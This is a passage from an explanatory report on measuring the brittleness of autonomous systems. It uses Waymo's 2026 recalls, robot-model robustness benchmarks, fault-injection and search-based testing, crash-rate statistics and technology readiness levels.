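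In April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected water on a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. The floodwater swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). On the day of the accident, Waymo barred its cars from more of the times and places where such flooding was likely. Waymo calls this an interim remedy for 3,791 cars in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), while it develops a final one. NHTSA replied by asking for an amended report describing the final remedy.

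Under a turnaround test, this restriction would count as reaching a narrower case, because it made the cars less likely to encounter floods without improving how they handle them. Waymo's report also starts its history with the accident on 20 April, but WPXI, citing a local newspaper, reports that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water in the same city on 4 April.

Waymo had more trouble with freeways, which it opened to public riders in three areas in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. They had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.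 In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes new software that recognises these zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. The company also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that enters a zone, which adds continuing work.

The reports do not list hours of labour, but their dates show how much time passed from the first listed event until every affected car had been updated.

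| Fault | First listed event | Update on all affected cars | Elapsed days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | 753 |
| Stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 |
| Flooded fast roads | 20 April 2026 | Restriction only, on the same day | Not finished at the time of the report |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 |

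The fall from 753 days to 56 and 79 may have had causes other than Waymo's system becoming easier to adapt. The later fleets were about three times as large, so a fault could appear sooner and more often. The school-bus fault came from a recent change that engineers could trace, and Waymo released its repair outside the normal schedule. Waymo was also losing rides while its cars stayed off the freeways, which gave it a strong reason to hurry.

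More seriously, an update on every car doesn't mean that the cars meet the required standard. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded at least five illegal passes after Waymo said it had fixed the school-bus fault, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Most of the violations came after the company said the remedy was in place, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. If it finds that the update did fail, the 56-day figure should become more than 400 days.

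The freeway repair also failed. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. A day later, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV pointed out that the new incidents had followed corrective action in May.

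Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had not finished a remedy. The other concerned manual traffic control. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something briefly blocked its view of the officer and the car was involved in a collision. Waymo had already completed the update for this problem on 6 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless cars.

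These incidents were rare for a company that said it provided over half a million trips a week, but they were clustered. Of the 13 construction-zone entries that Waymo listed for April and May, five happened on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars that run the same software and meet the same closure tend to make the same mistake, so an average failure rate understates how abruptly the fleet's performance can drop on a given day. Such a sudden drop is much closer to what Woods means by brittleness than the number of days a repair took.

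### The San Francisco power cut

The December 2025 blackout affected many Waymo cars at once in a similar way. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that the cars halted in traffic and caused gridlock, and CBS News describes them as shutting down. For the turnaround test, the blackout was a new case that the system faced without modification. Neither account covers the later repair, so they don't show how much work it took.

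Many familiar problems can amount to a structural change when they happen at once. A car that stops at a dark traffic light and waits for advice may be acting sensibly, but if hundreds do so together, each car's wait depends on all the others. Suppose ten remote assistants need three minutes for each request. One car waits a few minutes, but if 300 cars ask at once, the assistants need 90 minutes to help them all. These numbers are illustrative and do not reconstruct what happened in San Francisco. A developer could test the car at every dark light in the city, one at a time, without discovering the problem.

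The repair might involve better software, more staff or a rule that takes cars off the road before they block it. These options would produce very different turnaround figures, and the city's emergency services might not accept that they all meet the same standard.

### Whether new cities are getting easier

Waymo has kept adding cities while repairing these faults. When the school-bus recall became public, BGR named seven cities that the company planned to enter. By May 2026, Waymo had cars operating in at least five of them, although it had suspended service in San Antonio after the floods. IBTimes UK counted 11 US markets at that point. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) counted 15 metropolitan areas in November. Waymo said it was preparing for service in more than 20 further cities, including Tokyo and London, according to CyberGuy's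 *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*.

A company can open in new cities more often without spending less time on each one. Suppose every city needs 18 months of preparation. A company that begins work on a new city every six months will eventually open two a year. If it hires more people and begins one every month, it will eventually open twelve a year, although each city still takes 18 months and the same amount of labour. To measure the turnaround work, an assessor would need the start date and labour hours for each city.

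"Open" also has several meanings. In May, only five of the 11 markets had broad public access, and in November, only five of the 15 areas had freeway service. A company can open a city sooner by leaving out freeways, limiting the number of riders or keeping cars off the road in heavy rain. These may be good business decisions, but they postpone part of the work, and the assessor should add that work to the city's total when the company does it. San Antonio would look like a quick launch if the count left out the suspension and repairs that followed its opening.

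Permits and business choices lengthen the elapsed time without adding technical work. Waymo's freeway stoppages help to partly separate these delays from the technical work. In May, Waymo stopped freeway rides voluntarily. It took 28 days to start releasing new software and another nine to begin returning to freeways, so finding and fixing the fault took up most of the delay. In November, California's DMV ordered the stop, and it will review Waymo's evidence before lifting the ban. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order does not apply. If it returns to those freeways first, the extra wait in California will give a rough estimate of the time the permit process added.

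Even if hours per city fall, that could be because the cities are alike. After learning to drive in one, a system may meet very little that is new in the next. One way to check is to divide the hours by the number of factors, relations and goals that the city adds to the description of earlier ones:

work per new element = hours for the new city ÷ new elements in that city.

Suppose the first city takes 10,000 hours of work and contains 50 elements that the developers must handle, or 200 hours per element. A later city takes 1,000 hours and adds five new elements. The total has fallen by 90%, but only because there were fewer new elements. Each one still takes 200 hours, so the system has become no easier to adapt. If the later city had taken 500 hours, the work per element would have halved to 100 hours, and the developers could reasonably claim some improvement. The elements vary in difficulty,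 so the comparison works best over many cities.

A falling total would still be valuable to Waymo. Because the cars share software, a repair for construction zones in Phoenix also reaches the cars in Miami, and no one has to repeat it there. Faults spread the same way, as one did with the August 2025 release. The repairs have also carried over less well than this sharing might suggest, since cars entered construction zones again after both of the year's freeway repairs.

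Without knowing how many hours of work each city required, nobody outside the company can say how much of its faster expansion comes from a more adaptable system. The recalls suggest that a good part of it comes from similarity between cities. The cars' earlier driving had not prepared them for flooded roads and freeway closures, and the fixes took weeks or longer.

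## Tests that vary the conditions

Many researchers who study brittleness leave the system unchanged, vary the conditions it faces, and measure its performance under each. This lets them estimate, without a record of engineers' hours, how badly the system would do in a new situation before anyone has had time to adapt it.

### Benchmarks that shift the scene

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. To test robustness, researchers score a model on the ordinary tasks, change something in the scene, and score the model again without retraining it. They usually measure how many percentage points its success rate falls.

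Many developers of robot models report their scores on LIBERO, the family of simulated household tasks that RoboAuto also used. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except that the objects start in very slightly different places. They altered the tasks by changing the objects' appearance, the objects' positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the background and lighting.

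Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks had success rates as low as 0% on the varied ones. Moving the objects and changing the task lowered success rates the most. On one group of tasks with moved objects, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while the newer π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

The models had apparently memorised where to reach, so they did well only while the objects stayed near their usual places. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup, although the instruction still asked for the dressing. When they took the bottle away, the robot closed its gripper on empty air. It made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

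Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change and then built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. Most of the changes only alter the values of things already in the scene, so a turnaround panel would count many of them as parametric variations. Some still caused very large drops in success rate. The table gives success rates for four of the models.

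| Model | Original scene | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Instruction reworded | New background | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% | 77.1% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 80.0% | 34.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 67.7% | 70.3% |

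Scores in the original scenes are a poor guide to scores under changed conditions. UniVLA beat π0-FAST by almost 10 points in the original scenes but lost to it by 62 when the camera moved. When the arm started in a new pose, UniVLA did twice as well as π0-FAST. To choose the more robust of the two, a buyer has to know which conditions will change at the site.

A system's success rate can fall only slightly in a test because the system ignores what was changed. OpenVLA-OFT lost only about 16 points when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, because it was largely ignoring the words. When they deleted the instruction altogether, the model did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate dropped nearly to zero because it usually went for the original object.

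Combined changes also reduce performance more than their separate effects suggest. If one change leaves a model with 90% of its original success rate and another leaves it with 80%, both together should leave it with 72%, provided they don't interact. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per test, and it consistently did worse than this rule predicts. A benchmark that makes one change at a time will therefore tend to overstate how well a model copes with a site where several things differ at once.

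Robot models have improved quickly since then. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that scores 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% across LIBERO-Plus, a gap of about 10 points. OpenVLA-OFT's gap a year earlier was about 27. The newer model still has trouble with moved cameras and large rearrangements of objects. (RoboAuto's scores on these benchmarks aren't comparable, because it could make dozens of trial runs on each task before the researchers scored it.)

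How researchers report a drop in scores can also affect the comparison. A model that drops from 95% to 75% and one that drops from 40% to 20% have both lost 20 points, but that is about a fifth of the first model's score and half of the second's. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures each model's change from its own score on unaltered tasks, with the same test software for both. Publishing the scores before and after, not just the difference, lets readers compare either the points lost or the share lost.

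### Feeding a system invalid inputs

Stress tests use valid but unusual inputs, such as pictures from a camera that has been moved, and also inputs that should never occur, such as a speed that is not a number. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes ASTAA, a tool that runs tests of the second kind on robots and autonomous vehicles.

An engineer first reads the system's documentation and lists the messages its parts send each other and the safety rules that must always hold. For example, the vehicle must not move while its emergency stop is on. ASTAA then generates test cases from a stored list of troublesome values, such as infinity or the largest integer a computer can hold. Each case specifies a type of message, a field in it, a replacement value and a period of time. While the system runs, the tool intercepts the matching messages,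 changes that field and lets everything else through. It records any crash, freeze or broken safety rule.

A test that sends a robot bad messages must also let the normal ones through, because the robot depends on continual feedback and many faults appear only once it is under way. Of the 133 faults that Hutchison and colleagues could classify this way, 74 needed normal messages before or after the bad one. One vehicle's software enforced the speed limit except in reverse, when it compared the limit with a negative speed.

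Hutchison and colleagues counted faults and recorded what it took to trigger each one. They tested 17 systems over five years and analysed more than 150 faults from 11 projects. One bad value in one field was enough to trigger 42% of them. For example, one robot sped up indefinitely when its speed reading was not a number. Checking whether such a value exceeds a limit always returns false, so the software never detected that the robot was over the limit.

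Many of these faults look easy to repair. Hutchison and colleagues concluded that simple filters that reject impossible values would have prevented 58 of them, checks that related values agree would have prevented 40, and only 14 needed something else. A system can therefore fail badly in a stress test and still need very little turnaround work. Most of the systems were at the laboratory or prototype stage, so finished products may have fewer faults of this kind.

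The false angle readings on the 737 MAX could look ordinary, so checks for impossible values wouldn't have caught them. Testers have to try many sizes of error in many situations to find out how wrong a plausible reading must be before it causes trouble.

### Searching for the edge of the envelope

Nobody can try every situation, so automated search uses the results so far to decide what to try next.

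*Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes a search tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. An engineer chooses which factors may vary and how to score each simulated mission. The tool runs some missions and fits a rough statistical model to their scores. It then runs new scenarios where the model predicts very mixed results and has few samples, and repeats these steps. Finally, it looks for pairs of similar scenarios with different outcomes, which mark the edge of the competence envelope.

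In one such pair, an obstacle's coordinate changes from 0.80 to 0.79. One version leaves a narrow channel, and the vehicle hits the obstacle. In the other, the vehicle avoids the obstacle but then abandons its destination because the detour would use too much fuel. An engineer who tried only a few widely spaced positions could easily miss this difference.

Chance blurs the boundary between conditions where a system succeeds and conditions where it fails. Mullins and colleagues ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each, with realistic errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position. In three runs of the same scenario, the vehicle once succeeded completely, once stayed safe without finishing its mission, and once finished but broke a safety rule. It followed much the same plan each time, so the weakness was in its navigation, not its decisions. Engineers can use a result like this to decide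 where to start a repair, but not to estimate how long it would take.

Mullins and colleagues consider a sharp boundary desirable and even treat it as a sign of resilience. This seems to contradict Woods, who defines brittleness as sudden collapse. Whether a sharp boundary helps depends on whether operators know where it is. If they know that a vehicle becomes unsafe within 20 metres of an obstacle, they can keep it 25 metres away, whereas a blurred boundary would leave them unsure how much distance is enough. A sharp boundary they don't know about gives them no warning before the vehicle crosses it.

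Newer work uses search to choose faults as well as scenarios. In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, Hickey and Vlahopoulos (2026) simulated one vehicle following another in a convoy and interfered with the follower's GPS. The faults blocked the signal or shifted the reported position by a fixed or growing amount. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the most useful test cases from each round and varies them to make the next, chose when each fault began, how long it lasted and how large it was. It favoured test cases that produced severe and varied failures.

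By the last round, a position error of 1.1 metres that grew by 0.1 metres a second was enough to make the follower fail. After 30 seconds, that error would be 4.1 metres. Hickey and Vlahopoulos report that their method found many more failure conditions than random interference did. Because the method searches for failures, the share of its runs that fail does not measure how often the convoy would fail in ordinary use.

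### Performance against rising demand

Testers raise one demand, such as the number of boxes arriving each hour, in steps and plot the system's performance at each step. The resulting performance curve shows where the decline begins and how steep it is.

*Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, 1999) borrows terms from materials science for these curves. Hardness is how well a system performs within its specified limits, and ductility is how well it performs beyond them. The paper's examples come mainly from communications networks, but one of its formulas also suits the warehouse robot.

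Suppose the robot's table has room for ten boxes, including the one the robot is lifting, and any others wait on the floor. The load ρ is the average rate at which boxes arrive divided by the rate at which the robot can stack them. If arrivals and stacking times vary randomly in the standard way, and ρ is below 1, the share of boxes that find room on the table is

1 − ρ¹⁰.

| Load | Boxes that find room on the table |
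|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 97.2% |
| 80% | 89.3% |
| 90% | 65.1% |
| 95% | 40.1% |

Raising the load from 50% to 70% costs less than 3 points, while raising it from 90% to 95% costs 25. Nothing in the robot has broken, and a manager who had watched it only at 70% would have had little warning. (Bush and colleagues apply the formula to a network router that drops data when its queue is full. It overstates the losses there, because dropped data no longer takes up space in the queue.)

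They define brittleness as

hardness ÷ ductility,

using areas under the performance curve. If the stretches inside and outside the limits are equally wide, this is the same as dividing one average by the other. A robot that averages 98% inside its limits and 14% beyond them has a brittleness of 7, while one that averages 90% and 45% has a brittleness of 2. The ratio has an awkward property. If engineers raise the second robot's performance inside its limits from 90% to 99% and change nothing else, its brittleness rises to 2.2, although it does at least as well everywhere. Buyers should therefore look at both averages as well as the ratio.

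Woods uses a similar analogy for people and machines working together. In engineering, stress is the load on a structure and strain is how far the structure stretches in response. Woods suggests plotting how a joint system stretches as its work gets faster, problems spread and bottlenecks form. A curve for the whole laundry, rather than the robot alone, would include the extra capacity of the workers who fold sheets by hand and show when no more workers were available.

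### Whether neural networks fit the usual picture

People who call a system brittle usually mean that it works well within some limits and badly outside them. Lohn argued in 2020 that both parts of this description might be wrong for neural networks.

The first half of Lohn's argument concerns performance inside the limits. Safety standards for cars, aircraft and industrial equipment set levels that correspond roughly to tolerable failure rates. The best image classifiers of the time got their first guess right less than 90% of the time, and even with five guesses they failed on more than one image in 100. A camera system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so at 99% accuracy it would make 360 mistakes an hour. It would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to reach even the lowest aviation level that Lohn lists, about one failure in 1,000 hours. Lohn concludes that such networks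 have a reliability problem even in familiar conditions.

This comparison is harsh, as he partly acknowledges. The standards apply to whole systems, which can be more reliable than their parts if they have independent backups, and people also misclassify images. A single misread frame of video may do no harm if the system reads the next one correctly.

For the second half, Lohn relies on his tests with degraded photographs, in which accuracy mostly declined gradually, and on published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. The software got about 5% of words wrong on clear recordings of people reading aloud and 23% wrong on speakers with Indian accents. Human transcribers got 6% and 22% wrong on the same recordings. The software did worse than people on real noisy recordings, with an error rate of 22% compared with their 12%. Lohn notes that the software may have been trained on similar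 accents and noise, so these conditions may not have been new to it.

Later results from robot models support the first half of his argument. A success rate of 98.2% on familiar tasks means about one failure in 56 attempts. Few factories would accept a machine that failed so often, even though dropping a simulated bowl isn't a safety failure.

The second half holds for some changes but not others. Changing the background lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by less than 5 points. But when Zhou and colleagues moved objects further and further from their usual places, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond about 0.2 of the simulator's units. For π0.5, the limit was about 0.4. Memorised movements would explain such a sudden drop, because a gripper that reaches for the old position can still catch an object slightly out of place, but not one beyond its fingers.

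A gradual decline in average accuracy can also hide sudden failures on individual cases. Suppose a network recognises each of 100 photographs correctly until that photograph is darkened past a certain level, which differs from one photograph to the next. Accuracy over the whole set declines gradually, although the network fails abruptly on each photograph. This matters because a robot or a driver has to deal with one scene at a time.

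Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, looked for such cases in models that make predictions from tables of data, such as credit records. For each prediction, they replaced groups of inputs with neutral values, starting with the group that mattered most, and counted how many they had to replace before the prediction flipped. They combined this count with two other signs of weakening support into a fragility score. To check the score, they applied different disturbances, such as random noise, and noted which of the model's confident predictions were brittle.

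The score ranked a brittle prediction above a sound one about 91.5% of the time. Reviewing the 20% of cases with the highest scores would have found 88.9% of the brittle predictions, compared with 32% to 37% when using the model's confidence or a related measure. So these models can be confident about a prediction that depends on very little, which makes their confidence a poor warning of brittleness. Cenacchi and colleagues claim this only for the disturbances they specified, and they leave users to check whether real failures are similar.

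Lohn's warning against assuming that every network's performance will drop suddenly is still useful. But a gradual decline in average performance is weak evidence that a system won't fail suddenly in a particular case.

### When the two kinds of test disagree

A large fall in performance can take less work to repair than a small one. Suppose two warehouse robots each stack 95% of cardboard boxes correctly, and an assessor then tests both with clear plastic bags. The first robot's score falls to 35% because glare from the bags interferes with its camera. An engineer restores it to 95% in an hour by fitting a filter and adjusting the exposure. The second robot's score falls only to 75%, because its gripper tears some of the bags, but its developers need four months to design and test a new gripper.

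The second robot does better in a test that leaves both machines unchanged, and the first does better in a turnaround test. Both results are correct. The buyer can learn from the size of the drop in performance what will happen if bags arrive before anyone has prepared for them, and from the turnaround figure how long the problem will last and how much work it will take to solve.

To choose between the robots, the buyer can count failures over the four months, or about 80 working days. If 200 bags arrive each day, the second robot fails on 50 a day, or 4,000 in total. The first fails on 130 a day until an engineer repairs it and on 10 a day afterwards. If the repair takes place after t days, its total is

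130t + 10(80 − t) = 800 + 120t.

If the repair is made after one day, this comes to 920. The first robot has fewer failures as long as the engineer arrives within about 26 working days. It is probably the better choice for a buyer with a good service contract, while the second is better for a remote site that an engineer visits twice a year.

This sum is valid only if all failures are equally serious and can be corrected. If the bags contain irreplaceable medical samples, neither robot should handle them until it is repaired, and the first robot's quick repair becomes a bigger advantage. If dangerous goods may turn up without warning, the initial drop in performance matters more, because the harm could occur before the engineer arrives.

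Fei and colleagues' results include a real disagreement of this kind. They retrained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful simulated runs in altered scenes and retested it. Before retraining, it scored 97.6% in the original scenes. The last column gives the share of the lost points that it regained after retraining.

| Change | Before retraining | After retraining | Share of the loss regained |
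|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 55.6% | 92.8% | 89% |
| Noise in the images | 78.6% | 89.3% | 56% |
| Objects moved or added | 68.7% | 77.6% | 31% |
| Instruction reworded | 81.0% | 85.8% | 29% |
| Arm starts in a new pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 11% |

Moving the camera lowered the model's performance by 42 points, and rearranging the objects lowered it by 29. The same retraining recovered most of the first loss but less than a third of the second. In this case, the size of the drop did not predict how hard it would be to repair, since the larger drop was easier to fix.

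The results for the arm's starting pose show that the repair needed also depends on the method. Extra data barely helped OpenVLA-OFT, but a year later *ΔWAM* reported 96.2% under the same kind of change, using a different model and training method. These figures don't include hours of work, so they can't replace a turnaround log. But they show that a team working only on data could have logged a lot of effort on a problem that a new design largely solved.

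### Why these tests are easier to repeat

A turnaround test can use each case only once, so every new test needs another sealed case and more of a team's paid time. By contrast, researchers can run the same shifted benchmark on every new model, mostly unattended.

Tests that vary the conditions can be run on a sample of a benchmark. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used a 15% sample of LIBERO-Plus for its comparison, or 1,506 tasks with one run each. For a success rate near 80%, a sample of this size has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2 percentage points. The sample was large enough to distinguish two versions of a model on tasks with moved cameras, where the new version succeeded on 71 tasks that the old one failed and failed only 9 that the old one completed.

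Input injection and scenario search need more preparation, because an engineer has to describe each system's messages or choose the factors to vary. Software then generates and runs the tests, so developers can repeat them after every update.

Because the changes in a public benchmark are easy to repeat, developers can train their models on them. Fei and colleagues did this openly, using the same automated process to create training scenes and test scenes. Such training raises the score but makes it weaker evidence of how the model would handle a change that the benchmark doesn't contain.

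The larger limitation is that somebody has to choose each kind of change to test. Fei and colleagues chose their seven kinds of change by reviewing earlier work on robot benchmarks. None of the seven makes an object heavier or more slippery, so a model could score 100% and still fail with a damp towel. Hutchison and colleagues drew their troublesome values from earlier projects and added to them over the years. In scenario search, the engineer chooses the factors before the first simulation starts, so the software may find unexpected combinations of those factors but can't add new ones.

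Developers may dismiss a fault that a test finds. Testing with ASTAA showed that one robot arm accepted negative angles without limit, which would let it hit its own base. The developers ignored the report because they considered such an input implausible. They fixed the fault a few weeks later, after accidentally triggering it on the real robot and seriously damaging an expensive tool at the end of its arm.

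A turnaround panel also has to think of its cases, but it doesn't have to list everything that makes them difficult. If the panel asks for returned clothes in clear bags, the warehouse will supply real ones, with static electricity, loose labels and contents that shift when the robot lifts them.

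## Operating records, maturity ratings and safety cases

Regulators and insurers often have to judge a system without a turnaround log or a benchmark that varies the conditions. They can instead look at its operating record, a rating of the technology's maturity, or a written argument that the system is safe.

### How many failure-free miles are enough

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars covers n miles without a death. An unsafe fleet might have done the same by luck, so the record is convincing only if such luck would be rare. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

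e^(−rn).

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a tester needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r, or about 3 ÷ r.

A common benchmark for human drivers in the United States is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The required distance is then 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the same figure from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. *Driving to Safety*, the 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars went on sale.

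The arithmetic still holds, but fleets have grown. EVwire reports that by March 2026 Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver and was adding over 4 million a week, so it has probably passed 275 million since. That total meets the requirement only if there were no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

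*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million or so driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. By the formula, this shows only that the fatal crash rate was below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human benchmark.

The number of miles a fleet needs also depends on the benchmark. In the same areas and years, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 drivers per 100 million miles. A fleet could show that its rate was lower with 136 million miles without a fatal crash, half as many as the earlier benchmark requires. The benchmarks differ partly because the earlier one counts deaths and this one counts drivers, so a fatal collision between two cars adds two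 to the driver count.

Crashes are far more common than deaths, so they provide evidence much sooner. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* (Bishop, 2016), a mailing-list reply to the RAND report, suggested counting all crashes instead of just deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. Bishop read the required distance off RAND's graph as about 1 million miles. This method works best if driverless cars have the same mix of crashes as human drivers, since some kinds of crash are deadlier than others.

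### What the crash comparisons have found

The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo's own study of 56.7 million miles. It divides crashes into eleven types and compares Waymo's rate for each with a human rate drawn from police reports and state mileage figures. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers.

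The IIHS preprint is newer and independent, though it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures and has not yet been peer reviewed. Its main difficulty was that companies must report far more minor collisions than human drivers do. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any physical contact, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the written account of each incident and asked whether "a reasonable person" would have told the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. Of 736 crashes across all companies, they judged 159 to be reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars operating without a human driver.

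| City | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, so it means very little. The overall result is much firmer, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75% lower. The company's study and the institute's used different methods and both found large reductions, so differences in counting probably don't explain the whole effect.

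Injury comparisons need more care because an empty car has no occupants to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had no passengers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint that uses a language model to classify crash reports, estimated how much empty cars affect the comparison. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang left out the empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. The public benefits when a car that crashes has nobody in it, but this is not evidence of better driving.

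Jang also found that single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Bishop's shortcut is therefore less reliable than it looks, although a careful driver would avoid both types of crash.

Unlike turnaround figures, these records show how often people were hurt in ordinary traffic, including by causes that no panel would have thought to test. But they cover only the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeways from the human figures as well. The 68% reduction therefore gives no information about the closed freeway lanes that Waymo's cars entered in 2026, or about how long a repair would take.

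### Why new software or a new city weakens the record

The formula for failure-free miles works only if r stays constant and is also the rate that future passengers will face. A software update can break both conditions. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death but changes its software nine times, at equal intervals. The current version has then driven only 27.5 million miles, which by themselves show a rate below about 11 deaths per 100 million miles. The earlier miles still provide some evidence, because most of the software probably carried over, but we can't determine from the mileage how much weight to give them. An update can also make a car worse, as did the release that caused Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

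Insurers have a method for deciding how far to trust a short record, called credibility theory. In its classical form, the estimated claim rate for a city is

Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate across cities,

where Z runs from 0 to 1 and grows as the city accumulates miles. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied a more elaborate version to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The weights for the cities came out between 0.12 and 0.46. Even after all that driving, no city's own record counted for as much as half of its estimate.

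For example, if a city's own rate is 2 crashes per million miles and the average is 4, giving the city's own rate a weight of 0.46 produces an estimate of 3.1, and a weight of 0.12 produces 3.8. A city where the cars have never driven has no record, so its estimate must come entirely from elsewhere. Jang's method relies more on cities with similar roads, pedestrians and crash histories. This is sensible, but by Jang's calculation an operator would need about twelve cities to detect whether the method beats simpler ones.

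A turnaround log lists what the developers changed and which old cases they reran, which mileage figures leave out. An insurer could reasonably give the miles driven before a change more weight if the change was to the wording of a passenger alert than if it was a new method of predicting what other drivers will do. But the insurer can't calculate that weight from the log, because a one-line change can be more dangerous than a year of careful rewriting.

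### Technology readiness levels

Maturity ratings are useful before a system has much of an operating record. NASA introduced technology readiness levels in the 1970s so that its programmes could describe new technologies in the same terms. The scale originally had seven levels and now has nine.

| Level | What people have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | They have observed and reported the basic principles |
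| 2 | They have worked out a concept or use |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments support the most important function |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment |
| 6 | A model or prototype works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype works in the target environment |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests |
| 9 | The system has succeeded in real missions |

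Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argued that companies were claiming too high a maturity level for AI. Her argument depends on the difference between levels 6 and 7. Her standard for level 7 comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, which considers the risk of starting product development acceptably low once a technology has worked in its final form in a realistic environment. A realistic environment contains the difficulties of real use as they actually occur, while the "relevant" environment of level 6 contains only some of them. Many companies had given impressive demonstrations of driverless cars on sunny, well-marked roads in Arizona and California, which in her view put the cars at level 6.

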